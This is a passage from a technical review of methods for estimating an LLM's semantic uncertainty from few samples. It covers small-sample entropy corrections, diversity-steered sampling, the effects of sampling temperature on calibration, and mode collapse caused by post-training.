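SHADE, introduced in *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is another estimator of this kind, designed for samples of about five. It uses a version of Good–Turing that also considers answers seen exactly twice, and combines it with a different soft count from the same sort of network. When coverage is high, its estimated number of answers is the number observed plus the estimated missing mass times the soft count. SHADE then adds (*k* − 1)/2*n*, the usual correction for the bias of an entropy in nats. Pan and colleagues apply this correction to a number of answers without deriving it for that purpose.

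With five samples, SHADE's estimate of the number of answers was off by 2.9 on average from the number found in 100 samples, compared with 4.2 for the raw count and 3.7 for Good–Turing. With ten samples, SHADE's lead was smaller, with an average error of 3.0 compared with 3.7 for the raw count and 3.3 for Good–Turing. When three or more samples all give the same answer, no answer appears only once or twice, so SHADE's estimates are 1 for coverage, 1 for the number of answers and zero for entropy.

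### Getting a positive estimate from a unanimous batch

When all ten samples in a batch give the same answer, the counts contain no information about how many other answers exist or how likely those are. Any uncertainty estimate above zero has to get that information from another source.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, get it partly from a Bayesian prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing any samples. Suppose that a question has *K* possible meanings. Their prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a plausibility to every way of dividing the probability among the *K* meanings. It has one setting, *α*, which acts like a number of imaginary samples of each meaning. After *N* real samples, with *c* for each meaning, the average entropy under the updated beliefs is

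E[*H*] = *ψ*(*Kα* + *N* + 1) − Σ ((*α* + *c*)/(*Kα* + *N*)) *ψ*(*α* + *c* + 1).

Here *ψ* is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The sum includes meanings that never appeared, for which *c* = 0.

For ten identical answers and *α* = 1, this gives 0.25 nats if there are two possible meanings, 0.47 if there are three and 0.84 if there are five. With two meanings and *α* = 0.1, it gives only 0.04. All these estimates use the same ten samples, so they differ only because of the prior.

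The choice of *K* therefore needs justification. Ciosek and colleagues use 200 training prompts for each combination of model and dataset to estimate how common each value of *K* is. They then average the entropy over the values that are still possible. This assumes that new questions resemble the training prompts. A prior learned from trivia questions, which have few plausible answers, would give entropy estimates that are too low for open-ended questions.

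The method also uses the probability that the model assigned to each response. A meaning must be at least as probable as all the distinct strings seen to express it combined. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4, and both have appeared, then the meaning they share has a probability of at least 0.9, and all other meanings together have at most 0.1. The method excludes any assignment of probabilities to meanings that breaks these limits. It can produce an estimate from a single sample, because a response with a probability near 1 leaves almost no probability for other answers.

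Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, rely on the same probabilities without a learned prior. They add up the probabilities of all the distinct strings in the sample and subtract the total from 1, which gives the probability of every string that did not appear. Ordinary semantic entropy loses this information when it rescales the observed clusters to add up to 1. The evidential method keeps it and treats it as support for "any answer", divided equally among the observed answers and one extra category for everything else. (It also allows for vague answers, so that "Queen Elizabeth" can support "Queen Elizabeth II" as well as other Elizabeths.)

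In one example, Falcon-40B-Instruct was asked who created the fictional detective Sergeant Cuff. All five samples said Charles Dickens, although the right answer is Wilkie Collins. The strings that did not appear in the samples had a total probability of 0.202. The correction gives half of this to Dickens and half to an "other" category, so their probabilities are 0.899 and 0.101 and the entropy is 0.33 nats. When the model was asked for the term for how well a heavenly body reflects light, all five samples gave the right answer, albedo. The unseen strings had a total probability of 0.099, and the entropy was 0.20 nats. Ordinary semantic entropy is zero for both questions.

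The equal division is the method's weak point. An unseen string might mean the same as the observed answer, as "It was Charles Dickens" does, or it might name someone else. The method can't distinguish these cases, so in these examples it assigns half of the unseen probability to each. The problem grows with response length, because a long response has many possible paraphrases, each with a tiny probability. Nearly all the probability is then unseen, even if the model would always give the same answer. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues therefore restrict the method to short answers. The method also needs token probabilities, as the full Bayesian method does.

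For ten samples that all mean the same thing, the estimators behave as follows:

| Estimator | Entropy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chao–Shen | 0 | No singletons, so no estimated missing mass |
| Hybrid | 0 or slightly above | The network count can exceed 1 if some paraphrases seem closer than others |
| SENECA | 0 | Zero is the only self-consistent missing mass |
| SHADE | 0 | No answer appeared only once or twice |
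| Bayesian | Above 0 | Prior on the number of meanings, limited by string probabilities |
| Evidential | Above 0 | Probability of unseen strings, divided equally |

The hybrid's small positive values reflect how the entailment classifier scored different wordings of one answer, so they are not evidence of missing answers. For example, a network count of 1.1 instead of 1 would give an entropy of 0.09 nats.

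### Spending more samples on harder questions

Always drawing ten samples is more than necessary for a question the model always answers the same way, and too few for one with dozens of possible answers. The Bayesian method estimates the entropy as an average with a variance, and the variance shows how uncertain that estimate still is. Ciosek and colleagues keep drawing samples until the variance falls below a chosen threshold, so some questions need only one or two samples and others get many more.

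*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* tested its method on two Llama models and one from Mistral, using four sets of questions. Its text reports that the method needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to detect wrong answers equally well, a saving of 41%. The abstract in the journal's listing gives 53%, a saving of 47%. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a similar stopping rule with a search for responses that differ in meaning, and reported a saving of about 50% when few samples are available.

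These savings depend on which questions get fewer samples. When a model gives one short answer with a probability close to 1, the variance is small after the first draw and sampling stops. Stopping early is efficient for estimating the entropy, which is close to zero, but sampling stops just as quickly when the answer is wrong.

### Making the model draw different answers

Ordinary sampling finds rare answers only by luck, whereas *semantically diverse language generation* (SDLG) is designed to search for them. The method, described in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024), starts with one response and uses an entailment classifier to find the tokens that matter most to its meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", for example, replacing "Einstein" changes the meaning,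 but replacing "proposed" with "introduced" does not. SDLG scores each possible replacement on how much the original token contributes to the meaning, how far the new token would shift it, and the probability the model assigns to the new token at that point. It then makes a high-scoring replacement and has the model generate the rest of the response from there.

Responses found this way are not a fair sample of what the model would say, so counting them directly would make the model look more uncertain than it is. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each response the weight *p*/*q*, where *p* is its probability under the model and *q* is its probability under the altered sampling procedure.

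Suppose a model answers Olympia with probability 0.9 and Corinth with probability 0.1, wording each answer the same way every time. Its true entropy is 0.33 nats. Ten ordinary samples would all be Olympia 35% of the time, giving an entropy estimate of zero. If an altered sampler gave each city with probability 0.5, ten samples would all name the same city only 0.2% of the time. Each Olympia response would then have a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each Corinth response 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

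| Split of ten altered samples | Total weight, Olympia | Total weight, Corinth | Weighted shares | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Olympia, 5 Corinth | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 6 Olympia, 4 Corinth | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.93, 0.07 | 0.25 |

Without the weights, a 5–5 split would give an entropy of 0.69, more than twice the true figure. The weights correct the average, but they make some responses count far more than others. A common measure of the resulting loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 5–5 split it is 100/16.4, so the ten weighted samples are equivalent to about six ordinary ones.

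Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, change the token probabilities while the model generates a response. Before each token, their method compares the meaning of each possible continuation with the responses already collected, then lowers the token's log probability in proportion to its similarity to the closest one. They retrained a small part of an entailment classifier on truncated text so that it could compare unfinished sentences. Afterwards, they apply importance weights and reduce the remaining noise in the entropy estimate with a control variate, a related quantity whose random errors can cancel some of those in the estimate.

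With 16 samples per question, this method found more distinct answers than ordinary sampling or SDLG. Its effective sample size stayed above 0.4 of the actual number, or more than six of the 16. Its main drawback is that it takes longer, because each response depends on the earlier ones and the model can't write them in parallel as it can with ordinary sampling. SDLG can write its alternatives in parallel once it has chosen the replacements.

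Both methods need the model's token probabilities to calculate the weights. Neither guarantees that a missing answer will appear. If the altered sampler never produces an answer, that answer gets no weight, however probable it is under the model.

### A fault in the first version of semantic entropy

Aichberger and colleagues also criticise the way Kuhn and colleagues first calculated semantic entropy, which was to average −ln *p*(cluster) over the sampled responses. This is valid when the probability of each cluster is known, but a language model gives probabilities for strings, not meanings, so the probability of a cluster has to be estimated first. Aichberger and colleagues estimate it as the share of samples that fall in the cluster, then apply the usual entropy formula.

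Park and Cho trace the error to adding up the probabilities of only the sampled strings in each cluster. In the earlier example, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. If two samples are drawn and both are "Paris", the original calculation gives the whole cluster a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9. It therefore estimates the entropy as −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats, when the true entropy is 0.33. The error makes the model look too uncertain here, and its size depends on how many paraphrases are missing from the sample.

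The plug-in estimate for the same two samples would be zero, which is also wrong. The faulty version partly reflected the probability that the samples had missed, but it counted unseen paraphrases as uncertainty. Aichberger and colleagues found that the corrected calculation detected wrong answers better than the original.

### Does a better entropy estimate catch more errors?

Most users want a good entropy estimate because they hope it will help them find wrong answers. The evidence on whether more accurate estimates help is mixed.

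McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 uncertainty measures by how well they detected wrong answers. The hybrid entropy came fourth or fifth, ahead of the plug-in estimate, which ranked between seventh and eleventh. They give ranges because the AUROC values are uncertain. This result fits the idea that more accurate entropy estimates detect wrong answers better, but Chao–Shen also ranked between seventh and eleventh, even though it had a lower error than the plug-in estimate in every one of their tests. The network count, which doesn't estimate entropy, was among the top three.

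McCabe and Huang found much the same with five models of up to 32 billion parameters and six sets of questions. SENECA, Chao–Shen and three other corrected estimators all had a higher average AUROC than plug-in entropy. These five estimators were within about 0.0006 of each other, although in the simulations some had more than twice the error of others. The network count again came first, followed by the hybrid entropy and a version of SENECA that uses the network count.

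This is partly because AUROC depends only on how the questions are ranked. If a correction raises the estimated entropy of every uncertain question by a similar amount, the estimates become more accurate but the ranking barely changes. Corrections that use only the counts also give every unanimous question an entropy of zero, so they can't distinguish the right answers among those questions from the wrong ones.

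SHADE's results are harder to interpret. With five samples, its average AUROC was 0.694, against 0.671 for plug-in entropy. With ten samples, SHADE stayed at 0.694 while plug-in entropy rose to 0.705, even though SHADE was still better at estimating the number of answers. Pan and colleagues also list discrete semantic entropy as a separate method, although by their own definition it is the same calculation as plug-in entropy. Its average was 0.639 with five samples and 0.649 with ten. The scores for these two versions of one formula differ by more than the scores for SHADE and plug-in entropy, so the small differences between methods in this study are weak evidence about which is better.

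The clearest gains come from methods that use token probabilities. Averaged over Ciosek and colleagues' 12 combinations of model and dataset, the Bayesian estimator had an AUROC of 0.75 with two samples per question, compared with 0.68 for plug-in entropy. With five samples, the AUROCs were 0.78 and 0.76. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so the plug-in estimate has just two possible values, 0 and 0.69, and most questions have tied scores. Token probabilities break these ties, so the gain may come more from this extra information than from a better estimate of the missing answers.

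Results for evidential semantic entropy support this reading. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues compared it with seven other measures in 40 combinations of model and dataset, using five samples per question, and it won significantly more often than each of them. On trivia questions, it raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.83 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.79 to 0.80 for Falcon-40B-Instruct. But for Llama-2-7B, the probability of the unseen strings alone, without clustering or an entropy calculation, did slightly better on two of the four question sets.

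Changing how responses are sampled produced larger gains in Park and Cho's tests. Across 11 combinations of dataset and conventional (token-by-token) model, the average AUROC was 0.72 for ordinary sampling, 0.78 for SDLG and 0.81 for their own method. They used their own implementation of SDLG, and suspect that a simplified step for matching tokens between the models may have lowered its score. They applied the same weights and noise reduction to every sampling method, so the gains come from the responses themselves. Changing the sampling can also show the user a real alternative answer, which recalculating the original counts can't do.

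Even a perfect entropy estimate would not reveal confident mistakes. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.99 and one other answer the rest of the time, its true entropy is only 0.06 nats, and a better estimator would only get closer to that low value.

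## How does the sampling temperature change the estimate?

Corrections for small samples are meant to recover a model's answer distribution at its current settings. Temperature changes that distribution, so a user can make the same model look more or less certain without changing what it has learned.

### One-token answers

At each step, a model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits *l* into probabilities at temperature *T*:

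*p*ᵢ = exp(*l*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*l*ⱼ/*T*).

Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) describe the two extremes of the sampling temperature *T* in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. As *T* approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and the entropy approaches zero. As *T* grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely.

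Sampling at temperature *T* is equivalent to raising each token's probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/*T*, then dividing by the sum of the results. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots. If a model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5.

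| Temperature | Probabilities of the three answers | Entropy (nats) | Chance that five samples all give the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.59 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 1.04 | 2% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes a unanimous batch of five almost four times as likely. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because a thousand samples at 0.5 would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.78 probability at that temperature. With one-token answers, a user could convert the frequencies back to temperature 1 by raising them to the power *T* and rescaling them to sum to 1, but this can't restore an answer that never appeared.

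### Longer answers

No such conversion exists for longer answers, because the software applies the temperature to each token separately. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof. At temperature *T*, the probability of a whole response is its original probability raised to the power 1/*T*, divided by the product of the totals used to rescale the token probabilities at each step. Those totals depend on the tokens already written, so the divisor varies between responses. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that sharpening each token is equivalent to sharpening the whole response only at the last token. One-token answers are the simple case because their only token is the last one.

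Lowering the temperature can even change which answer is most common. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model begins a response about Zeus with "The city was" 55% of the time, and then names Olympia 60% of the time and Corinth 40% of the time. In the other 45% of responses, it just answers "Corinth". Corinth is then the answer in 67% of samples, but at a temperature near zero the model almost always begins with "The city was" and names Olympia.

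| Temperature | Begins "The city was" | Olympia | Corinth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Corinth is twice as likely as Olympia at temperature 1, but near temperature 0 the model picks the likelier opening and then the likelier city after that opening, which can be Olympia. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 also makes the model's answers agree less, whereas one-token answers would agree more. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that low temperatures generally favour tokens that lead to many individually unlikely continuations over tokens that lead to a few likely ones. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) called token-by-token scaling "myopic" and instead trained models to sharpen or flatten the distribution over whole sequences.

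This matters for methods that use two temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues measured the spread of answers at temperature 1 but graded a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1. In the example above, the spread would mostly reflect support for Corinth, while the graded answer would usually be Olympia.

### Top-p and top-k truncation

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With *p* = 0.75, the model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keeps its first two answers, which become 0.67 and 0.33. The third answer can't appear however many samples the user draws. Good–Turing and similar corrections can't detect the loss, because they only estimate how much of the truncated distribution the samples have missed.

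Truncation and a low temperature can reinforce each other. If the software applies the temperature first, as is common, a setting of 0.5 raises the top answer's probability to 0.78. That alone exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.75, so top-p removes both alternatives and every sample gives the same answer.

Top-k sampling keeps only a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Moslonka and colleagues used a cutoff of 50, which usually removes very little probability. In 180,000 tokens from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model at temperature 1, the median probability outside the top ten tokens was already below 0.0001. But many tokens are predictable, so the median is weak evidence about the few positions where the choice of token determines the answer.

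### Why published scores are hard to compare

Kuhn and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5 when they introduced semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues later used 1.0. For the model with three one-token answers, the entropy is 0.59 nats at temperature 0.5 and 0.90 nats at 1.0. A rule that flags any question with entropy above 0.7 nats would flag this one at 1.0 but not at 0.5.

Moslonka and colleagues note that the OpenAI interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, typically return log-probabilities calculated at temperature 1, whatever the sampling temperature. A likelihood-weighted score can therefore combine samples from one distribution with probabilities from another. For example, if ten samples drawn at temperature 0.5 split 8–2 between the first two answers, the weighted entropy is 0.35 nats with probabilities from temperature 1 and 0.22 nats with probabilities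 from temperature 0.5.

Log-probabilities calculated at temperature 1 can reveal uncertainty that sampling at a lower temperature hides. For example, five samples at temperature 0.5 may all give the top answer, even though that answer has a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1, leaving 0.4 for other answers.

### Fitting the temperature to labelled questions

Lamb and colleagues tested whether a temperature fitted to data works better than the usual fixed settings. They used instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to answer questions from memory on TriviaQA and Natural Questions (a collection of real search queries), while on SQuAD they were given a passage containing the answer. For each of 2,000 test questions per dataset, the researchers drew ten responses and took the answer from the cluster with the highest confidence. They repeated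 the procedure four times.

They fitted one temperature for each model and dataset, using about 60,000 questions with known answers. One method chose the temperature that made the reference answers most probable. Another also rewarded spread-out probabilities wherever the model's top token was wrong. They then chose the method with the lowest Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, on 2,000 further questions.

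The study compared seven ways of assigning confidence to a cluster of responses. One counts samples, which gives the agreement rate, and two use the total or average likelihood of the responses. Three more combine counts with likelihoods, and the last adjusts for how evenly likelihood is spread within a cluster. To measure calibration, Lamb and colleagues sorted questions by confidence, divided them into equal groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The results for the agreement rate, where zero is perfect, were:

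| Model and questions | Labelled 1.0 | Labelled 0.5 | Fitted | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 1.26 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 1.80 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 1.18 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 2.00 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 2.41 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 1.70 |
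| Llama, SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 1.38 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 1.75 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 1.09 |

The labels for the two fixed temperatures, 0.5 and 1.0, are probably swapped. As printed, Mistral's error on TriviaQA is 0.062 at 0.5, rises to 0.175 at 1.0 and falls back to 0.064 at 1.18. For the same model and dataset, fitting chose a temperature of 1.00 for five of the seven measures, so their calibration errors should match those labelled 1.0. Four of the five instead match those labelled 0.5 to within 0.001.

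If the labels are swapped, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 cut the average error on TriviaQA and Natural Questions from 0.30 to 0.14, and fitting the temperature cut it to 0.08. Fitting gives the lowest average error on these two datasets whether or not the labels are swapped. Every fitted temperature for the agreement rate was above 1, which suggests that these models were overconfident at the standard setting, possibly because of their post-training.

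Fitting the temperature did not improve calibration on SQuAD. The models answered about 95% of those questions correctly, so near-unanimous agreement among samples was justified. Flattening the probabilities mostly made correct answers look doubtful.

For discrimination, the clearest results are for Qwen. These are the AUROC scores of entropy calculated from cluster counts:

| Questions | Labelled 1.0 | Labelled 0.5 | Fitted | Platt scaling | Adaptive temperature |
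|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 | 0.839 | 0.843 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.746 | 0.759 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 | 0.665 | 0.579 |

Platt scaling learns a separate multiplier and offset for every token in the vocabulary. Adaptive temperature scaling trains a small neural network to choose a new temperature at each position. Neither did as well as a single fitted temperature. For the agreement rate, their average calibration errors on TriviaQA and Natural Questions were 0.16 and 0.17, about twice as high. Lamb and colleagues suggest that adaptive scaling uses its flexibility on common words that carry little meaning. It reached almost zero error on its training data but did worse on the test questions.

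Discrimination improved most on SQuAD, where calibration got slightly worse. A likely reason is that at a low temperature, the sampled answers to most SQuAD questions all agree, so those questions tie at zero entropy. A higher temperature separates questions with a close second answer from those without one, even though it lowers confidence in many correct answers.

Fitting the temperature did not always improve discrimination. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the AUROC of the agreement rate was 0.728 with the fitted temperature, compared with 0.722 and 0.748 for the two fixed settings. Discrimination also depended on which answer was graded. With the fitted temperature, the AUROC of likelihood-weighted entropy for Qwen on Natural Questions fell from 0.795 to 0.737 when Lamb and colleagues graded a separate low-temperature response instead of the most confident cluster.

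They also varied the number of samples from 5 to 25, for Llama on Natural Questions. AUROC barely changed. Calibration improved with more samples, mostly within the first ten. The fitted temperature gave better calibration at every sample size, as one would expect if extra samples reduce sampling error but not the model's overconfidence.

The best temperature varied widely, even for one model. Llama's was 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions, so a user can't safely reuse a fitted value on a new kind of question. Fitting a new one requires more questions with known answers.

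### Using several temperatures at once

In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) avoided fitting a temperature by drawing each response at a different one. They drew five responses per question, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. They tested the method with five uncertainty measures on four models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, using trivia, search, biomedical and arithmetic questions.

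In the Monte Carlo Temperature experiments, no single temperature worked best everywhere. With semantic entropy, Falcon-40B did best at 0.6 on TriviaQA but at 0.3 on arithmetic, while Falcon-7B-Instruct did best at 1.0 on TriviaQA. The benchmark was the fixed temperature that scored highest on the test questions themselves, which a user couldn't know in advance. On average, Monte Carlo Temperature, which mixes temperatures, scored 3.77% below this benchmark. The fixed temperature that had worked best on other models and datasets scored 5.34% below it, and a fixed temperature picked at random scored 5.85% below. Monte Carlo Temperature beat the temperature chosen from other models and datasets in 63% of comparisons and the random one in 72%.

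Cecere and colleagues also report "statistical parity" with the benchmark, meaning they found no significant difference. Some gaps were still sizeable. For Mistral on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.754 with mixed temperatures and 0.824 with the best fixed temperature.

These tests measured discrimination, not calibration. Mixing temperatures does little to correct agreement that is too high. For the model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the top answer's probability averages 0.78 over the five settings, the same as at a fixed temperature of 0.5. With the mixed temperatures, all five samples give that answer 27% of the time, compared with 8% at temperature 1. The highest setting is also only 1.0, which is below every temperature that Lamb and colleagues fitted for the agreement rate.

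### Confident errors at 1.0 and 0.5

Sampling at temperature 1 still leaves many confident mistakes. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes on questions that a model could apparently answer. They kept TriviaQA and Natural Questions questions that the model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) and five at temperature 0.5. They then put the same questions into other natural-sounding prompts and collected the wrong answers.

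Simhi and colleagues decided which of these errors were confident by using the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones, with equal numbers of each. With semantic entropy at temperature 1, 11% to 31% of the errors counted as confident for Mistral-7B and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They report similar results at temperature 0.5.

These figures cover only errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, so they are not rates for all wrong answers. The test for knowledge is also weaker than it looks because it used a low temperature. A model that gives the right one-token answer with probability 0.6 at temperature 1 would still answer correctly on all six attempts in this test 29% of the time.

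### Is a higher temperature enough?

Low temperatures hide real alternatives, and a fitted temperature above 1 can correct average overconfidence. But raising the temperature doesn't help identify which answers are wrong, because the softmax formula uses only the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.9 on each of two yes-or-no questions, and is right on one and wrong on the other. A temperature of 2 lowers both probabilities to 0.75, so they still don't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

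Temperature may affect right and wrong answers differently. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) measured Qwen3-4B's average next-token entropy on competition mathematics. On easy and medium questions, entropy rose faster with temperature in wrong solutions than in right ones, so a higher temperature could help separate them. But on hard questions, correct solutions did not necessarily have low entropy.

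Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, argues that sampling at low temperatures underestimates uncertainty and sampling at high ones adds noise. For each of 300 grade-school maths problems, Zhao sampled five completions after every step of a solution and checked whether the entropy of the final answers kept falling. Solutions where it did were more accurate than the others, by 23, 17, 22 and 14 percentage points at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The 95% interval for the gap at 0.7 ran from 9.5 to 34.3 points, so the differences between temperatures could easily be chance, and the comparison doesn't settle whether Zhao is right.

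The noise comes from the huge number of tokens that make no sense in a given position. Each has a tiny probability, but a high temperature raises all these probabilities at once. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer with probability 0.999 and the right one with probability 0.0001, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over 100,000 meaningless tokens.

| Temperature | Wrong answer | Right answer | Meaningless tokens |
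|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 1.5 | 0.697 | 0.0015 | 0.302 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.0010 | 0.904 |

Real models don't spread the remaining probability so evenly, so nonsense usually increases more slowly with temperature, and Lamb and colleagues could use temperatures as high as 2.41 on short answers. Nonsense has more chances to appear in a long response, since every token is a separate draw. In this example, ten samples at temperature 1.5 would include at least one meaningless answer 97% of the time, and the right answer only 1.5% of the time.

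## Does post-training make a model agree with itself too much?

Lamb and colleagues used higher temperatures to correct overconfidence. A likely cause of that overconfidence is post-training, which turns a base model, trained only to continue text, into an assistant.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model, called a reward model, that predicts which responses people prefer. In maths and coding, a program can check the answers and reward the correct ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal as RLHF but learns from pairs of preferred and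 rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

After this training, models often repeat a few favoured responses where the base model would have varied. Researchers call this mode collapse.

### How rewards concentrate probability

If reward were all that counted, a model could do no better than to give its highest-scoring response every time. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that this remains an optimal solution even when other responses have the same reward. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Training then maximises

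average reward − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*ref),

where *π* stands for the new model's probabilities, *π*ref for the reference model's, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A larger *β* keeps the new model closer to the old one.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution in a few lines. Take the derivative of the objective with respect to the probability of one response *y*, add a constant *λ* to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the result to zero:

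*R*(*y*) − *β*(ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*ref(*y*)) + 1) + *λ* = 0.

Solving for *π*(*y*) shows that it is proportional to

*π*ref(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*).

Suppose the reference model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first answer's reward is 0.3 higher than the others'. If *β* is 0.1, the first probability is multiplied by e³, or about 20, while the other two stay as they are. This gives 10.04, 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum gives 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. Other values of *β* lead to these results:

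| *β* | Probabilities of the three answers | Entropy (nats) | Chance that five samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.57, 0.26, 0.17 | 0.97 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.73, 0.16, 0.11 | 0.76 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.22 | 78% |
| 0.05 | 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.02 | 99% |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that collapse is often the correct solution to this objective, not a failure of the training algorithm. The ratio between two answers' probabilities changes exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With a *β* of 0.001, which the paper gives as an example of a low setting, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies that ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If two answers have equal rewards, their ratio stays the same, so an answer that was much rarer than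 the other before training remains much rarer.

Some developers leave out the penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximising average reward causes collapse by itself, because training pushes each answer in proportion to its current probability. If two acceptable answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a wrong one has 0.4, the first acceptable answer gets twice the push of the second, so its lead grows.

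Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, claiming that without a penalty, every optimal solution puts all the probability on a single correct response. This is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same average reward. Also, when a model collapses onto a single wording of an answer, the agreement rate doesn't change, because semantic clustering ignores differences in wording.

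### When the reward does not track the truth

The formula for the optimum includes the reward but has no term for whether an answer is true. If the third answer in the example had the higher reward, its probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.83 at a *β* of 0.1, even if it were false.

In RLHF, the reward represents what people prefer, and people can prefer a familiar or confident answer to a correct one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work which found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

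Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that even a slight majority among raters can have a large effect. Reward models commonly set the difference in reward between two responses equal to the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 55% of raters prefer the first of two answers, the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With a *β* of 0.1, a model that gave each answer half the time before post-training would give the first one 88% of the time afterward. Five samples from it would all give that answer more than half the time, even though the raters were almost evenly divided.

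Concentration can also spread beyond the questions used in training. Dierking and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all test questions, including those on topics absent from training. These were questions of value and the training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment doesn't measure how much ordinary post-training inflates agreement on facts.

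### Why a base model might be calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model's agreement rate can come to match its accuracy as a by-product of learning to predict text.

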